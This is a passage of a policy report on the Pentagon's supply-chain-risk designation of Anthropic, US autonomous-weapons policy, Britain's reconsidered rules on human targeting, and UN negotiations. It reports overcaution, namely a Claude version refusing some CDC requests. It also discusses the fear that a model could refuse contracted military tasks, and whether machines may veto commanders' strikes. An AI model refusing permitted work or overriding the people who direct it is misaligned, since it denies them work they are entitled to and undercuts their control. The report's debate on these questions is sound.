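On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court rejected Anthropic's argument that the second law requires malice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover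 "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree. Morse bases this on only three major cases since 2018, in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

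Meanwhile the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the department had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

### Whether the company held a veto

Hegseth's accusation covers several arrangements that would give a supplier very different amounts of power. The two restrictions were promises in a contract and did not give the machine a veto. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. If an officer had broken one of the promises, the contract would not have stopped the weapon, and Anthropic might never have found out.

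A supplier would have much more power if officers needed its permission during an operation. Michael wrote in March that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin described this as an offer to relax a restriction, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

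Both descriptions can be accurate. The call would have given the department more freedom than a fixed ban, but an officer under missile attack might have had to wait while an executive decided whether to grant the exception. Hegseth's complaint is strongest here. The executive's choice would have been an operational decision, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim, in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, that the limits concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making".

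A refusal that a company trains into its model is closer to a machine veto. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks the department believed its contract allowed. If a commander relied on such a model to direct air defences, an unexpected refusal could get his crew killed.

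The courts disagreed about this risk. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but the majority found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Lin stressed that a new version has to replace the old one completely, and that the department and outside firms test it first. These tests would probably reveal a model that refused ordinary targeting work, but they could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions, as they could with any supplier's model. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

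### Whether a supplier may restrain commanders

The best argument for a supplier's limits is that the supplier may know where its product fails. Setting such limits is not taking command, just as an engineer who puts a five-ton limit on a bridge does not command the army's trucks. The department had accepted Anthropic's two restrictions and cleared the company to support top-secret work while they were in force. Judge Lin noted that the department was also free to buy from another supplier.

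Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects that the ruling underestimates the department's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that operations become uncertain when the supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, so the disagreement is about selling to the military with conditions attached.

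Thayer's worry is reasonable if a supplier can change its conditions during a war or enforce them without warning. It is weaker if the supplier states a condition in advance, the buyer accepts it, and it rules out a kind of use instead of judging particular operations. Officers can plan around such a condition, as they plan around a missile's range. The two written restrictions were of this kind, so they seem legitimate. A secret refusal would not be legitimate, nor would a requirement to telephone the company in the middle of an attack.

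Even legitimate conditions protect civilians poorly. The department can buy from a rival that imposes none, and a supplier that cannot see how officers use its product will not know if they break the terms. A supplier may also abandon its limits to win a contract, or train its model to treat doubtful vehicles as hostile because the customer wants more targets. Anthropic's own restrictions would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people reviewed and approved that target. They would also have allowed software that only warns commanders or blocks their strikes, because it does not attack anyone.

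A legislature is better placed to set limits because its rules can bind every supplier and commander, and voters can remove its members. Until it acts, only existing law and the department's own policy limit commanders under "any lawful use".

### What American policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve each attack, so a captain may exercise enough judgement just by deciding when to switch on a Phalanx gun.

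Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before developers start work and again before units receive them. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or request further instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. American policy therefore requires some machines to hold fire, but only to carry out the commander's intentions. It does not say what should happen when the commander wants to fire and the machine has detected a reason not to.

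The directive is closest to the second of the three positions, in which people decide and machines assist them, although it also permits weapons that attack without further approval. Both supporters and opponents of a machine veto could cite its wording. Supporters could say that leaders exercised judgement when they chose what the machine would block. Opponents could answer that the commander at the scene must be able to exercise judgement, which he cannot do if he is unable to lift the block. Deveraux's proposal to define human judgement across the whole process of an attack would help only if the definition specified whose judgement prevails.

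Hegseth's contract clause does not settle the question either, because it is compatible with all three positions. It stops suppliers from prohibiting lawful uses but does not specify which of those uses commanders should choose. The department could comply while buying software that advises commanders, software that blocks their strikes, or weapons that select their own targets.

The directive is Pentagon policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it. An act of Congress would be harder to remove. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) reported in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that senators were taking steps to restrict how the department develops and uses AI, but they thought important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

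### Britain reconsiders human target selection

British officials are considering whether to drop a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report on 1 June. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates.

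The official's remark is about competition and does not show that machines would carry out fewer wrongful strikes. Semafor also mentions a more practical reason for autonomy. In Ukraine, Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and some drones can then choose their own targets. An army with only remotely controlled drones might have to call off the attack. Armies could accept missing some threats this way, or limit autonomous attacks to places where civilians are very unlikely to be, such as a stretch of front line that residents have left.

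The report describes a rule under reconsideration, which was still being debated in November. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticised Britain's plans over human control and the danger to civilians, and the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry could not show whether the change had made wrongful strikes more or less common.

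The existing requirement is closest to the second position, because software can propose targets as long as a person chooses among them. It might still allow a machine veto, since a machine that blocks a strike on the van has not chosen a target. Without the requirement, a British drone could pick its own targets. That would not amount to adopting the third position, because nobody would have decided whether the drone may attack a van that an officer has told it to spare.

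### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but the convention has no protocol on them. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contains elements that could form the basis for an international agreement but does not specify whether the agreement should be legally binding.

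States considered binding limits on autonomous weapons at a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so a few states could block an agreement. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Russia prolonged the negotiations to obstruct stronger limits.

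The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November with a weaker result than most participants had wanted. The experts now have two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The September report had not promised a binding treaty, and the conference declined to strengthen the process by requiring one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

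The new mandate does not commit states to any of the three positions. The treaty that the Red Cross wants would come closest to the first, because it would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the others. But News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention. A program that only stops a strike a person has ordered neither selects nor attacks targets, so even this treaty could leave the machine veto unregulated.

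The wording of a rule might still affect whether a machine may block a strike. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The meaning of "meaningful human control" is disputed, but it usually requires that a person have enough information, time and power to decide on the use of force. If the requirement is meant to stop machines from starting attacks, a machine could block the strike on the van without violating it. But if the commander must have the power to decide either way, a block he cannot lift would violate the requirement, even when the van is carrying a family.
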